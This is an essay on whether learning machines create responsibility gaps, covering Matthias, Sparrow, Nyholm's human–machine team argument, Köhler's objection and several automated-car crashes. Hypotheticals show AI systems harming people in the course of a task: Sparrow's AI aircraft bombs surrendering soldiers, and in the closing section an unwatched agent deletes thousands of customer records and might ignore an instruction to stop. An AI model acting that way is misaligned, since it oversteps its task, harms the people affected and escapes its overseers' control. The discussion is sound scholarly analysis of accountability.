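# Human–machine teams and human responsibility for what machines do

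## Responsibility and the harm that machines do

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm that seems to call for a responsible party, yet it would be unfair to hold anyone morally responsible. Philosophers of technology have argued since 2004 over whether machines that learn create such gaps. Their examples range from a robot pet that injures a child to a weapon whose attack would be a war crime if a soldier had carried it out. Some who doubt that the gaps are common reply that such machines seldom work alone. They argue that people set the machines' goals, watch over them and can switch them off, so the people and machines form a human–machine team, and the people in it are responsible for what the machines do. Whether that reply succeeds depends partly on what "responsible" means, since the word has several senses in ordinary speech and in law.

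### Senses of responsibility

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian at dusk while its automated driving system is switched on. A woman is in the driver's seat. One company designed the car, and another trained the software that recognises people in the road.

When a car hits a pedestrian its sensor missed, the car is causally responsible for the injury, and the sensor is too, in part. No moral conclusion follows from this, since fog or a fallen tree can also be causally responsible for a crash. A person is blameworthy if the harm came from her wrong behaviour and she has neither a justification nor an excuse. Condemnation, sanctions or punishment may then be appropriate. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call blameworthiness "culpability" in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*.

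Answerability is the duty to explain oneself. The pedestrian may ask the woman in the car why she was looking at her phone, or ask the software company why it ran no trials in poor light. Both may owe the pedestrian an answer, even if a good answer would clear them. Legal liability is what the law makes a person or firm pay or undergo, and it can exist without blame. Under strict liability, a manufacturer compensates the victim even though nobody has shown it to be at fault. When a country's law makes no one liable, it still makes sense to ask who was morally responsible.

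All of these concern a crash that has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility concerns what people ought to do to prevent one, such as testing the software or watching the road. How much of it falls on the woman in the driver's seat depends on the kind of automation. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) summarises the car industry's SAE scale, which runs from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, the human still counts as the driver and must supervise constantly. From level 3 upwards she does not count as driving, though at level 3 she must take over when the system prompts her to.

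Companies have used the ambiguity over responsibility. In May 2016 a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the car. Tesla promised better sensors, which comes close to admitting that the car was part of the cause, but also said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Google, by contrast, accepted "some responsibility" when one of its test cars hit a bus that February, and promised to update the software.

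### Control and knowledge

Philosophers disagree about the exact conditions for blame, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out three that most accounts share. The person must have had some control over what happened, been able to know what her actions might lead to, and acted freely. The debate about machines is mostly about control and knowledge, since nobody supposes that the engineers or drivers were coerced.

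Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give an example with an ordinary car. A wheel comes off while a woman is driving and causes damage. She is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. Her excuse is weaker if any of these conditions is not met. A driver who skips inspections cannot excuse herself by saying she didn't know the wheel was loose, because she is judged by what she could reasonably have known. Similarly, the woman in the driver's seat of the automated car has a poor excuse if she had already seen the system miss people at dusk. Her excuse is much better if the system had never failed before and she had only half a second to react.

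### The case for responsibility gaps

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that learning machines remove both conditions. With an ordinary machine, he observes, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. In a few accidents, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the loss, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle drops into a hole.

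In another version of the case, the vehicle learns. It stores video images of the ground it crosses, records how hard each crossing was, and uses this data to steer around terrain that looks difficult. Again it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle chose its route using data it collected after landing. Matthias makes the same point about a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove mathematically that waiting times will converge on a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

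Matthias explains the examples by describing how programming has changed. A programmer who writes every statement of a program can inspect, explain and correct it, and any errors are hers. A neural network stores its information in a large matrix of numerical weights that no one can read directly, so its designer can only run test cases and look at the results. In reinforcement learning, a system keeps learning by trial and error while in use, so errors are part of how it learns. Genetic programming adds a layer of code that the machine itself has produced. Matthias thinks each step shifts control from the programmer to the machine and its surroundings. He adds that human supervision often doesn't solve the problem, because the machine may have better information than its supervisor or work too fast for her. He also thinks that society will not give up such machines.

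The argument is weaker when it moves from single events to risks. Matthias argues that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not answer the question of responsibility. But a manufacturer that knows its error rate knows what risk it is exposing people to, and that is relevant to blame. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the maker might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warning, but he sets the matter aside as a different point. He largely leaves open whether someone who knowingly puts a risky machine to work is thereby responsible for what it goes on to do.

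In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) considers a harder case. An aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The bombing is not due to a targeting error or confused orders. The machine has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten others, but none that could justify the act. If a human pilot had done this, a war crimes charge would follow immediately. Sparrow examines who might be to blame.

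The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent, and they may not have been. If they warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, those who deploy it take on the risk. More fundamentally, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

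The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for responsibility, because she knew that the weapon might go wrong and sent it anyway. Armies already hold whoever orders an artillery barrage responsible for the shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but rejects it for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the outcome but do not determine it. The risk of punishing an officer for a decision she did not control grows with the weapon's autonomy.

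The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. On Sparrow's account, to be morally responsible is to be a fit object of praise and blame, and so of reward and punishment. Punishment must make its target suffer in a way that we should feel remorse for if we learned the target was innocent. Confining or scrapping a robot might satisfy a wish for revenge, but it would not be punishment. Sparrow grants that some future machine might meet this standard, but it would then be a moral person, so sending it into battle in place of a human would no longer spare a life.

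Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who acts independently enough that his commander does not control him but understands too little to deserve punishment. He holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, and concludes that deploying such weapons would be wrong.

Sparrow's conclusion depends on how autonomous weapons become, which he left open. He thought that those of 2007 were still much like artillery. He granted that having a human approve every decision to fire would avoid the problem for a time, but he expected this safeguard not to last, because combat is getting too fast for human reactions and the radio link to a supervisor is an easy target. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer to identify which dots on the screen are hostile.

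Sparrow's argument depends heavily on the inference that if an act comes from an agent's own ends, nobody else can be responsible for it. That is doubtful among humans, since we sometimes blame a superior for what her subordinates chose to do. The comparison with grown children also assumes that no one is still supervising the machine.

Kneer and Christen put what is common to Matthias and Sparrow into a short form that they call the root argument. Lightly reworded, it runs:

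1. Self-learning, autonomous systems cannot bear moral responsibility for their actions.
2. In certain situations, no human, whether programmer, user or owner, can justly bear moral responsibility for those actions either.

Therefore the harmful actions of such systems can create responsibility gaps.

The claim about machines is the less disputed of the two. According to Kneer and Christen, nobody in the debate maintains that robots ought to take the blame. The team argument challenges the second premise. That premise is modest, because it applies only to "certain situations" and one genuine case would make it true. Finding a responsible human in ordinary crashes and military operations therefore shows that gaps are rarer than Matthias and Sparrow feared, not that there are none. The premise also names only programmers, users and owners, although a company or an army might bear responsibility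 as an organization.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that writers on the subject have conflated several problems, and they distinguish four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, everyone involved in a harm has a legitimate excuse, as when a crash was avoidable but no individual could have predicted or prevented it. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to give her patient the reasons for the diagnosis. A public accountability gap is a similar failure in government, as when an agency allocates welfare benefits with a private contractor's software and no one can or will explain a mistake to the citizen it affects. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when engineers, managers or users do not recognise their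 obligation to prevent harm, or lack the ability or the will to meet it.

The gaps can occur separately. In the pedestrian's case, the software company might fully explain the failure and still have a good excuse, or it might be plainly negligent and unable to explain what its system did. Matthias and Sparrow write about culpability, and defenders of the team argument mostly do too, so blameworthiness is the main question in what follows. There is a retribution gap when people want someone punished but no one deserves it, so we can't tell whether there is one without first deciding whether anyone is to blame.

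Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap predates learning machines. It already existed in large bureaucracies and companies as the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contributed a little. An automated car adds more contributors. Besides its driver and manufacturer, there may be a supplier of digital systems, a firm that does the machine learning, other drivers whose trips provide the data, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. Opaque software makes it harder to establish what any of them could have foreseen.

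### Teams of people and machines

Engineers talk about teams of humans and machines because they want better performance, which has little to do with blame. In research on human–AI teaming, a team is broadly one or more humans and one or more AI systems that work interdependently towards a shared goal, each with capabilities the other lacks. Researchers apply the term loosely. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 experimental papers and sorts their teams into five types, ranging from an AI assistant to groups. In one study, a person and a facial recognition system decide together whom to admit to a building. In another, two people and an AI fly a reconnaissance mission and take photographs. Hughes and Habli find that the standard definitions offer no clear way to tell a teammate from a tool, beyond somebody's perception that the AI is a teammate. Calling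 a car and its driver a team therefore doesn't establish who is to blame when the car hits someone.

The military version of the idea puts more weight on supervision. A much-quoted source is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense but does not speak for the department. The board's task force wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy. It criticised the habit of ranking systems by "levels of autonomy", because such rankings draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the person who operates or supervises it. It said designers should instead decide which thinking and decision-making tasks go to the human and which to the computer, and expect the division to change during a mission. The report told commanders that "all machines are supervised by humans to some degree", and that there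 are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

This is a weaker reply to Sparrow than it seems. The Board used "autonomy" to mean the automation of a particular function within programmed limits, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* explains, whereas Sparrow was imagining a machine with goals of its own. He also wrote that most existing systems needed some human supervision, but he worried that the need was shrinking. The phrase "to some degree" is also vague enough to cover both an operator who approves each shot and an engineer who reads the logs a week later.

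Still, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, based an argument about responsibility on the Board's picture of machines under human supervision. In this team argument, automated cars and military robots do not act independently, because they pursue goals that people have set and are supervised by people who can stop them or change how they work. They therefore act as part of a team that humans lead, and those humans are responsible for what the team does, even when the machine does most of the work.

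## The argument from supervised machines to responsible humans

Nyholm argues that philosophers writing about automated cars and weapons often treat the machine as an agent by describing it as making decisions. They then assume, without much argument, that it makes those decisions alone. He quotes Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, who writes that when someone uses an automated car "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine". If that were right, it would be hard to say what the person in the car had done wrong. Nyholm accepts that these machines are agents, even fairly sophisticated ones, but denies that they act on their own.

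A 2015 article by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, which Nyholm criticizes, shows where the assumption can lead. They ask who should be held responsible when an automated car crashes. They argue against holding manufacturers responsible, because that might discourage them from developing a beneficial technology. They also argue against holding the individual user responsible. They think crashes will be so rare that nobody can fairly expect her to watch the road closely enough to prevent one. And since every user imposes the same risk on others, blaming only those whose cars hit someone would make blame a matter of luck. They therefore propose to hold all users responsible together, through compulsory insurance or a tax. Nyholm suspects that many people would find this insufficient because they would still want to see someone punished. That would leave the retribution gap that the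 philosopher John Danaher described in 2016.

### Why unpredictability is no excuse

Suppose a woman uses equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. She knows that it is dangerous and that she can neither predict nor control what it will do. If it injures someone, we can sensibly hold her responsible, because she chose to use it. Nyholm concludes that unpredictability and lack of control create a responsibility gap only if they result from the machine being an agent in some substantial sense. He is replying directly to Matthias, who excused the makers of the lift and the Mars vehicle because they could not have predicted what happened.

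However, the example doesn't cover people who have good reason to think a machine is safe. The woman knows that her device is dangerous, so she meets the knowledge condition for blame even though she can't say what the device will do next. The driver in Kneer and Christen's example, whose wheel came off despite regular checks, is blameless, and nobody thinks a wheel is an agent. Lack of foresight can therefore remove blame even when the machine has no agency. Nyholm could answer that the loss of the wheel is a plain accident, and that a responsibility gap requires a harm that seems to call for a culprit. But then a death caused by a software fault that no test would have found might also be a plain accident, and agency would matter less than he suggests.

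### A ladder of agency

Nyholm distinguishes four kinds of agency, each of which adds something to the one before. He limits all of them to particular domains, such as traffic.

Basic agency means pursuing goals based on representations of one's surroundings. Nyholm's example, from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. Principled agency adds rules about how the agent may pursue its goals. For example, a footballer tries to get the ball into the net but may not carry it there. Supervised agency, which Nyholm calls "supervised and deferential", adds an authority who watches and can stop the agent or take over, much as a referee can step in during a match. Responsible agency adds the ability to understand criticism of one's conduct and to respond by defending it or changing it. A player must accept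 the referee's decision, but responsible agents can dispute criticism because they treat one another as rough equals who owe each other reasons.

An automated car has the first three kinds. It steers towards its destination using its sensors and an internal model of the road, and it follows the traffic rules its makers programmed into it. In some designs the person in the seat can also overrule it, and in others the engineers who monitor and update it can. The car cannot discuss the reasons for a turn or take responsibility for making one.

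A small child is on the same rung. He can cross the room to get his toys and follow his parents' rules while they watch, but he can't yet argue about whether the rules are good ones. He can do far more kinds of things than the car can. An adult has all four kinds of agency and can also act without a supervisor. Nyholm adds three further comparisons, about acting alone, acting with others and being in charge:

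| | Automated car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, but also capable of unsupervised agency |
| Responsible agency | No | No | Yes |
| Can act independently | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can collaborate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can be the responsible authority in a collaboration | No | No | Yes |

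A car counts as an agent only because the lowest level of agency requires little. Nyholm is a functionalist about agency, meaning that he classifies agents by the functions they can perform. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, takes the same approach and adopts three conditions from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. Köhler thinks that even the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero probably meets these conditions, since it tracks the board, aims to win, and makes moves that tend to lead to a win. On a functionalist view, it doesn't matter whether these states are in a brain or a computer.

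Supervised agency depends partly on what somebody else is doing, unlike the kinds of agency that consist of following rules or responding to criticism. If the driver falls asleep and the engineers stop monitoring, the car is no longer a supervised agent, although nothing inside it has changed. The car's own part is to defer, by stopping or handing over control when someone tells it to.

### Whose goal it is

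A parent watches her child play with his toys. He is playing because he wants to, and Nyholm calls this individual agency. If she tells him to rake the leaves and watches to make sure he does it properly, Nyholm calls this collaborative agency, even if she does none of the raking herself. She supervises him in both cases, but only the raking serves a goal she has set, and she monitors and corrects the work with that goal in mind.

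Nyholm thinks automated cars are like the child with the rake. The person who needs groceries decides that the car should go to the store, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely it should drive and by what rules. Similarly, commanding officers set a military robot's strategic goals, and if they are unhappy with its performance, they can stop using it or ask the engineers to change it. In both cases, people are in charge of the machine, even though it may do most of the work.

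Nyholm uses "collaborative agency" to mean doing something together with another agent. Köhler agrees that these machines have supervised agency but denies that this is enough for joint action, in which agents act on a shared intention.

Sparrow also compared the machine to a child, though his example was a child soldier whose commander does not control him. He and Nyholm agree that the machine can act but cannot deserve punishment. They disagree about whether anyone is in charge of it.

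### The argument in steps

Nyholm does not number his premises, but his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Unpredictability and lack of full control do not by themselves excuse the people who use a machine. A responsibility gap arises only if the machine acts as an independent agent.
2. Automated cars and military robots are agents, but people supervise them and can stop them, take over from them or update them.
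3. People also set the goals that these machines pursue.
4. An agent that pursues someone else's goal under that person's supervision is collaborating with her, and so is not acting independently.
5. Suppose that one party starts, supervises and manages a collaboration and is capable of moral responsibility, while the other party is not capable of it. Then the first party is responsible for what the two do, even if the second does most of the work.
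6. The people who work with these machines are capable of moral responsibility, and the machines are not.

Therefore those people are responsible for what the machines do, and there is usually no responsibility gap.

The claims about supervision and goals are factual, so they may be true of one machine and false of another. The moral claim is in premise 5, and Nyholm supports it with an example about a bank robbery.

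### Five cases and two crashes

In the first of Nyholm's five cases, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work. The adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. The adult is clearly the one to hold responsible, and the child may not be responsible at all.

The second case replaces the child with a car. A person travels in autopilot mode, supervises the driving, and would take over or give new instructions if needed. Nyholm holds her responsible as an active supervisor. In the third case, the car's designers and makers monitor how it drives and regularly update it to fit their judgement of how it should perform. Here he thinks the main responsibility belongs to the designers and makers.

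The remaining cases are military. Commanding officers set a robot's goals and will stop using it if it does not help to achieve them. Nyholm holds the officers responsible, citing command responsibility, the idea that commanders answer for what their subordinates do. In the last case, the robot's designers also watch whether the officers are satisfied, and alter the robot if they are not. Since several people now supervise the robot, Nyholm thinks we should worry about which of them is most responsible rather than whether anyone is.

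Nyholm takes the two car cases from crashes in 2016. On 14 February, Google's test car hit a bus in Mountain View, California, damaging the car but injuring nobody. According to Nyholm, human drivers had always taken the blame for earlier collisions involving Google's automated cars, and this was the first time the company accepted any. Google promised an update to help the car predict the behaviour of large vehicles such as buses, which fits the case of the maker who monitors and updates. The Tesla crash that May was, on Nyholm's account, the first fatal one. It fits the case of the supervising driver if we accept Tesla's statement that the customer is always in control. Nyholm says that assigning responsibility this way makes sense for a driver who really is supervising.

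But a company cannot make its customer a supervisor just by calling him one. Nyholm stipulates that the person in his example is supervising the car and would take over. Whether the man in the Tesla was supervising depends on what happened on the road. Tesla promised better sensors for spotting moving objects in strong sunlight, as a maker that monitors and updates its cars would. The car therefore fits both cases, with a driver supervising one trip and a company supervising the model. If supervision brings responsibility, Tesla had some as well.

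The cases also differ in when the supervisor can act. The driver can prevent an imminent crash, while engineers who update a car after it has driven badly can prevent only later ones. Nyholm sees a clear parallel between the supervising driver and the officers, but an officer who withdraws a robot after it has bombed surrendering soldiers had no control over that bombing. She might not even withdraw it, because the officers in Nyholm's example stop using the robot only if it fails to serve their goals. Sparrow's aircraft may have served its commanders' goals very well, since nobody had to guard the prisoners. If the officer is responsible for the first such bombing, it must be because she decided to deploy the robot. If there is a second, she is also responsible for having kept it in service.

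### Five questions for finding who is responsible

Nyholm does not offer a formula for identifying the responsible humans. He suggests asking five questions about a car in autonomous mode, and nearly identical ones about a military robot:

1. Who is supervising and controlling it?
2. Who can start it, take over from it, or at least stop it?
3. Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
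4. Who is better placed to observe how it behaves on the road?
5. Who understands how it works, at least in broad outline?

He adds that even without direct control, a person can be responsible because of rights, such as ownership, or because of their role. The owner of a car has reason to keep it in repair even when she isn't in it. A test driver whose job is to watch the road has a duty that an ordinary passenger does not.

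Nyholm does not work through the questions for each of his cases. For a privately owned car, the likely answers are these:

| | Car supervised by its driver | Car monitored and updated by its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision and control | The driver, during the trip | The maker, across many trips |
| Starting, taking over, stopping | The driver | The traveller starts the trip; the maker can change the software |
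| Driving style | Mostly the maker's choice, though the driver can give instructions | The maker's choice |
| Observation | The driver sees this road now | The maker sees patterns over time; the traveller sees this road |
| Understanding | The driver knows roughly what it can do; the maker knows more | The maker |
| Ownership | Usually the driver | The traveller |
| Role | Driver, with a duty to watch | Passenger; the maker has a duty to maintain the system |

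For the supervised car, most of the answers name the driver. But she did not choose how it brakes or how much room it gives a cyclist, and she may not know which conditions make its sensors unreliable. This weakens the case for holding her responsible when one of these causes a crash. For the car that its maker updates, most of the answers name the maker, although the traveller chose the destination and may be the only person who can see the road. Google's test car was a simpler case, because Google owned it and the person inside was part of the company.

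The questions help to find candidates, but they do not establish how much each answer counts. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that the answers can point to different people. Nyholm himself acknowledges that when a traveller sets the goal and a company determines the means, it is hard to tell which of them is more responsible, and he does not try to settle the question.

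### Testing the bank robbery

The adult in the bank robbery starts it, supervises it, could stop it, and can understand that it is wrong. Nyholm's example combines all of these features, so we cannot tell from it which of them makes her responsible. We can find out by removing them one at a time.

Suppose the robbery is the child's idea, and the adult only supervises him but could stop it by telling him to. We would still blame her for letting it go ahead. Yet by Nyholm's test the child is acting individually, like the child with his toys, because the goal is his own. So an adult can be responsible for what a supervised child does even when the two are not collaborating in Nyholm's sense, which means that whether an act is collaborative or individual does not settle who is to blame for it.

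In the next case, the adult plans the robbery, gives the child the gun and goes home. Going home does not excuse her, but it may affect what she is responsible for. She is responsible if the child shoots a cashier, because anyone who sends a child into a bank with a gun should expect that. It is less clear that she is responsible if he steals a bicycle on the way back.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) draws on the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings about the crash. The car's software detected the woman six seconds before the impact but changed its classification of her several times. By design, it held back emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened, and the driver was not paying adequate attention. It would be strange if a supervisor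 could escape responsibility by failing to supervise, so having the duty to watch must count as well as actually watching. The Board also found that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed to the death. Uber chose to put the car on the road and to rely on the driver's attention, and those choices are grounds for holding the company responsible even if the driver is also at fault.

Suppose the adult planned the robbery and is watching it on a camera from across town, with no way to reach the child. She is still responsible, because she started it knowing she would be unable to stop it. But if she had no part in starting it and no duty to prevent it, being unable to stop it would excuse her entirely. So the power to stop something matters most for people who did not start it.

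In the final case, a second small child replaces the adult. This child has the idea, gives the orders and could call off the robbery, but neither child is to blame. Moral capacity is therefore the only one of the four features that the supervisor must have to be responsible. It isn't sufficient, because the bank's customers have it too and aren't responsible for the robbery. The supervisor must also have started the robbery or been able to stop it.

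This helps the team argument in one way, since somebody nearly always sets a car or a military robot going. But the adult in the example wanted a bank robbed, which is wrong, while the person going to the grocery store wants nothing wrong and nobody in the car wants a crash.

The parent who has her child rake leaves is a closer comparison. Suppose the child swings the rake and hits a neighbour in the face. Whether the parent is to blame depends on whether she knew that he swings rakes around, whether she was watching, and whether she had time to stop him. These are the control and knowledge conditions again, and Matthias argued that learning machines prevent people from meeting them.

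The robbery is still a good reply to Sparrow, who inferred that if an act comes from an agent's own choice, no one else can be responsible for it. The child chooses where to point the gun, and the adult is responsible anyway. But the example does not show that a supervisor is responsible for harm that she neither wanted nor could have foreseen.

### If machines are not agents

Some philosophers deny that machines are agents, and Köhler names Michael Robillard as one of them. On a stricter conception of agency than the functionalist one, a car's "goal" is only a convenient description of what engineers built it to do, and the car doesn't decide to brake, just as a mousetrap doesn't decide to close.

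If that is right, the middle of Nyholm's argument fails. Collaboration requires at least two agents, so a car could not collaborate with its driver, and the comparison with a child would not hold. But he could keep much of his conclusion, because he holds that only an agent can create a responsibility gap. A car that is not an agent is a piece of equipment, and its user is in the same position as the woman with the randomising device. The five questions would also still be useful, since we can ask who controls a crane or understands how it works.

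He would lose the idea that a person can be responsible for an outcome because she leads a team. A user of equipment is responsible if she knew or should have known that it was dangerous, or if she used it carelessly. When a well-tested car fails in a way no one could have expected, that standard gives no reason to blame anybody. The team argument seemed to offer a reason, though the rake example suggests it was never a good one.

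Nyholm returned to the question of agency in his book *Humans and Robots* (2020). According to Sand's review, *Sven Nyholm* (2020), Nyholm doubts that we can always say clearly whether a robot is an agent. He treats the question as partly normative and connects it with who should bear responsibility. Because people tend to see robots as agents, he recommends a "moderate conservatism" that looks for acceptable ways to interpret them as agents of some sort. Sand asks what would follow if the only acceptable interpretation were that robots are not agents.

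The argument could also become circular. It was supposed to establish what kind of agents machines are and then work out who is responsible for them. If our views about responsibility help decide whether a machine is an agent, its agency cannot independently support those views. The circle need not be vicious, since we could adjust both sets of views until they fit together. But someone who starts with different views about responsibility would then have no reason to accept Nyholm's description of the car.

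Morales (2023), in *A Review of Humans and Robots*, reads Nyholm as now treating robot agency as a distinct kind with its own standards, rather than as an imitation of human agency. Morales objects that the book does not explain how robot and human agency relate to agency in general. None of this changes the verdict about responsibility. Sand reports that the book keeps the comparison with parents and children, along with the questions about who supervises the machine, turns it on and understands it.

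### How much the argument claims

Nyholm concludes that his account leaves "much less room" for well-founded worries about responsibility or retribution gaps than other ethicists have supposed. He says we should "almost always" see the agency of automated cars and weapons as part of a collaboration with humans, but he grants that a real gap might open if a robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere, or if people lost control of their machines. *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) makes the stronger claim that there are no responsibility gaps. On that view, a harm caused by a machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators.

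Nyholm's conclusion also depends on what people decide to build. He says we must design and use cars and weapons that we can control and can update or at least stop. If manufacturers ignored this advice, his account would not cover the machines they made. He does not apply it to every robot either. He says it might make sense to want a robot companion to be much more independent than a car.

What counts as a gap is also somewhat ambiguous. In describing the debate, Nyholm says responsibility gaps are cases where it is "unclear or indeterminate" who is morally or legally responsible. By that standard, a crash could involve a gap even if several people are plainly at fault, provided we can't tell who is responsible for what. Nyholm leaves such questions open, and de Jong thinks worries about gaps therefore remain justified. If instead a gap exists only when it would be unfair to hold anyone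 responsible, Nyholm's conclusion is easier to defend, because it requires only one person we can fairly blame.

His more recent work gives more attention to the possibility of gaps. In the abstract of his talk *AI, Positive and Negative Responsibility Gaps*, Nyholm (2024) says he will offer a general argument for why AI might create them. Besides negative gaps, where people cannot justifiably be blamed for a bad outcome, he describes positive gaps, where people cannot justifiably take credit for a good one. He argues that the two are not equally easy to fill, because people have different incentives for claiming credit and accepting blame, and the conditions for deserving them also differ.

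The abstract of a later chapter, Nyholm (2025), in *The Future of Human Responsibility*, again raises the possibility of gaps in both praise and blame. Neither abstract mentions collaboration between humans and robots or withdraws the earlier conclusion. An argument that AI *might* create gaps is consistent with the claim that automated cars and military robots seldom do. But the earlier paper was written to calm worries about gaps, while the later work treats them as a problem that may need a solution.

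### Agents that work unwatched

Nyholm's examples were cars and military robots. In 2026, people also give tasks to AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out long sequences of actions on a computer. Suppose an employee asks one to reorganise her company's customer records overnight, and while she is asleep it deletes the records of several thousand people.

The agent pursued a goal the employee set, and it may have followed rules the company or the developer gave it. It is less clear whether it was a supervised agent. Nyholm's definition requires an authority who is supervising the agent and can stop it or take control. The employee could have stopped it, but she was asleep. If supervision means someone is watching at the time, the agent was unsupervised for most of the night.

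Nyholm often uses "supervision" more loosely. The engineers in his examples supervise a car by reviewing its performance and updating it, and they don't have to be watching when it crashes. In that sense, the overnight agent is supervised if the employee checks its work in the morning, or if the developer studies its failures and changes the next version. The agent then keeps its place on the ladder, but the supervision is weaker evidence that anyone is responsible. The employee could stop the agent, but she had little control over the deletion because she had no way of knowing it was happening. An alarm that woke her before any large deletion would have given her more control.

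Long tasks also make it harder to say whose goal the agent is pursuing. The employee asked for tidy records, but the agent may have decided on its own to merge duplicates and then to delete whatever it could not merge. An agent does not become independent just because it fills in some steps. Nyholm's car chooses when to change lanes on the way to a store that its passenger chose. But the more steps an agent fills in, the less we can infer from the original instruction about what the person who gave it was prepared to accept. An agent that ignored an instruction to stop would no longer be deferential, however closely someone was watching.

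The employee is like the adult who planned the robbery and went home, except that she did not intend anything wrong. She is responsible for starting the task and for leaving it unattended. Whether she is to blame for the lost records depends on what she knew about the agent's reliability, whether she had kept a backup, and whether she needed to give it permission to delete anything.

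## Whether people and machines act together, or people use machines

Nyholm draws his conclusion about responsibility from cases in which two agents act together, so his argument works only if a driver and her automated car also act together. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler accepts that automated cars are supervised agents, and he agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in the car cases and the bank robbery. But he thinks people can supervise an agent without acting together with it. On his view, the driver is responsible because she is using the car, which is a more familiar reason for holding someone responsible.

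### What it takes to act together

Two friends going for a walk together may look the same as two strangers who happen to walk down a street side by side, but only the friends are performing a joint action. Philosophers who write about joint action agree that it requires a shared intention. In this case, the friends intend that *they* go for a walk. Philosophers disagree about what sharing an intention involves, and Köhler considers three accounts.

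The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people share an intention only if they have committed themselves to one another. When two friends go for a walk together, each is obligated to do their part and entitled to expect the same of the other, so one can complain if the other wanders off without a word. Gilbert does not think these obligations are moral. Köhler replies that only an agent with the capacities of a moral agent could have them, because breaking one exposes the agent to much the same criticism as breaking a moral obligation. If so, a machine that isn't a moral agent cannot share an intention, however well it performs. The same argument would rule out small children, but parents seem to go for walks with them all the time, which is a reason to doubt either Gilbert's account or Köhler's reading of it.

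John Searle's account excludes machines more directly. For Searle, each friend has a "we-intention" of the form "we intend to go for a walk". It cannot be broken down into ordinary individual intentions, and Searle regards it as a biological phenomenon, so a computer cannot have one. Köhler adds that dropping the biological requirement would not help Nyholm much, because if a we-intention cannot be explained in simpler terms, we have no criterion for checking whether a machine has one.

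Michael Bratman's account gives Nyholm his best chance, in Köhler's opinion, because it builds shared intentions out of individual ones. Suppose that Anna and Ben might go for a walk. They intend to do so together if and only if they meet three conditions:

1. Anna intends that they go for a walk, and Ben intends that they go for a walk.
2. Each of them intends that they do this because of both intentions, and in accordance with them and with subplans that mesh.
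3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Subplans mesh if the activity can be carried out in a way that fits them all. If Anna wants to walk by the river and Ben wants to be home by six, their subplans mesh if they can take a river walk that gets Ben home in time. Common knowledge means that each knows what the other intends, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Since none of the conditions involves obligations or biology, a machine could in principle meet them.

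### A driver and her car

Suppose a woman is riding home in a self-driving car while she watches the road, and that the functionalists are right and the car has intentions. To meet Bratman's first condition, she and the car must each intend that the two of them drive home. Köhler points out that nothing in the case requires these intentions. We can say instead that the car, at her command, intends to drive to her address, and that she intends to use the car to get home. The car then does everything she wants from it and is still a supervised agent. But neither intends that *they* drive home, so the first condition fails. The other two also fail because they refer back to those intentions.

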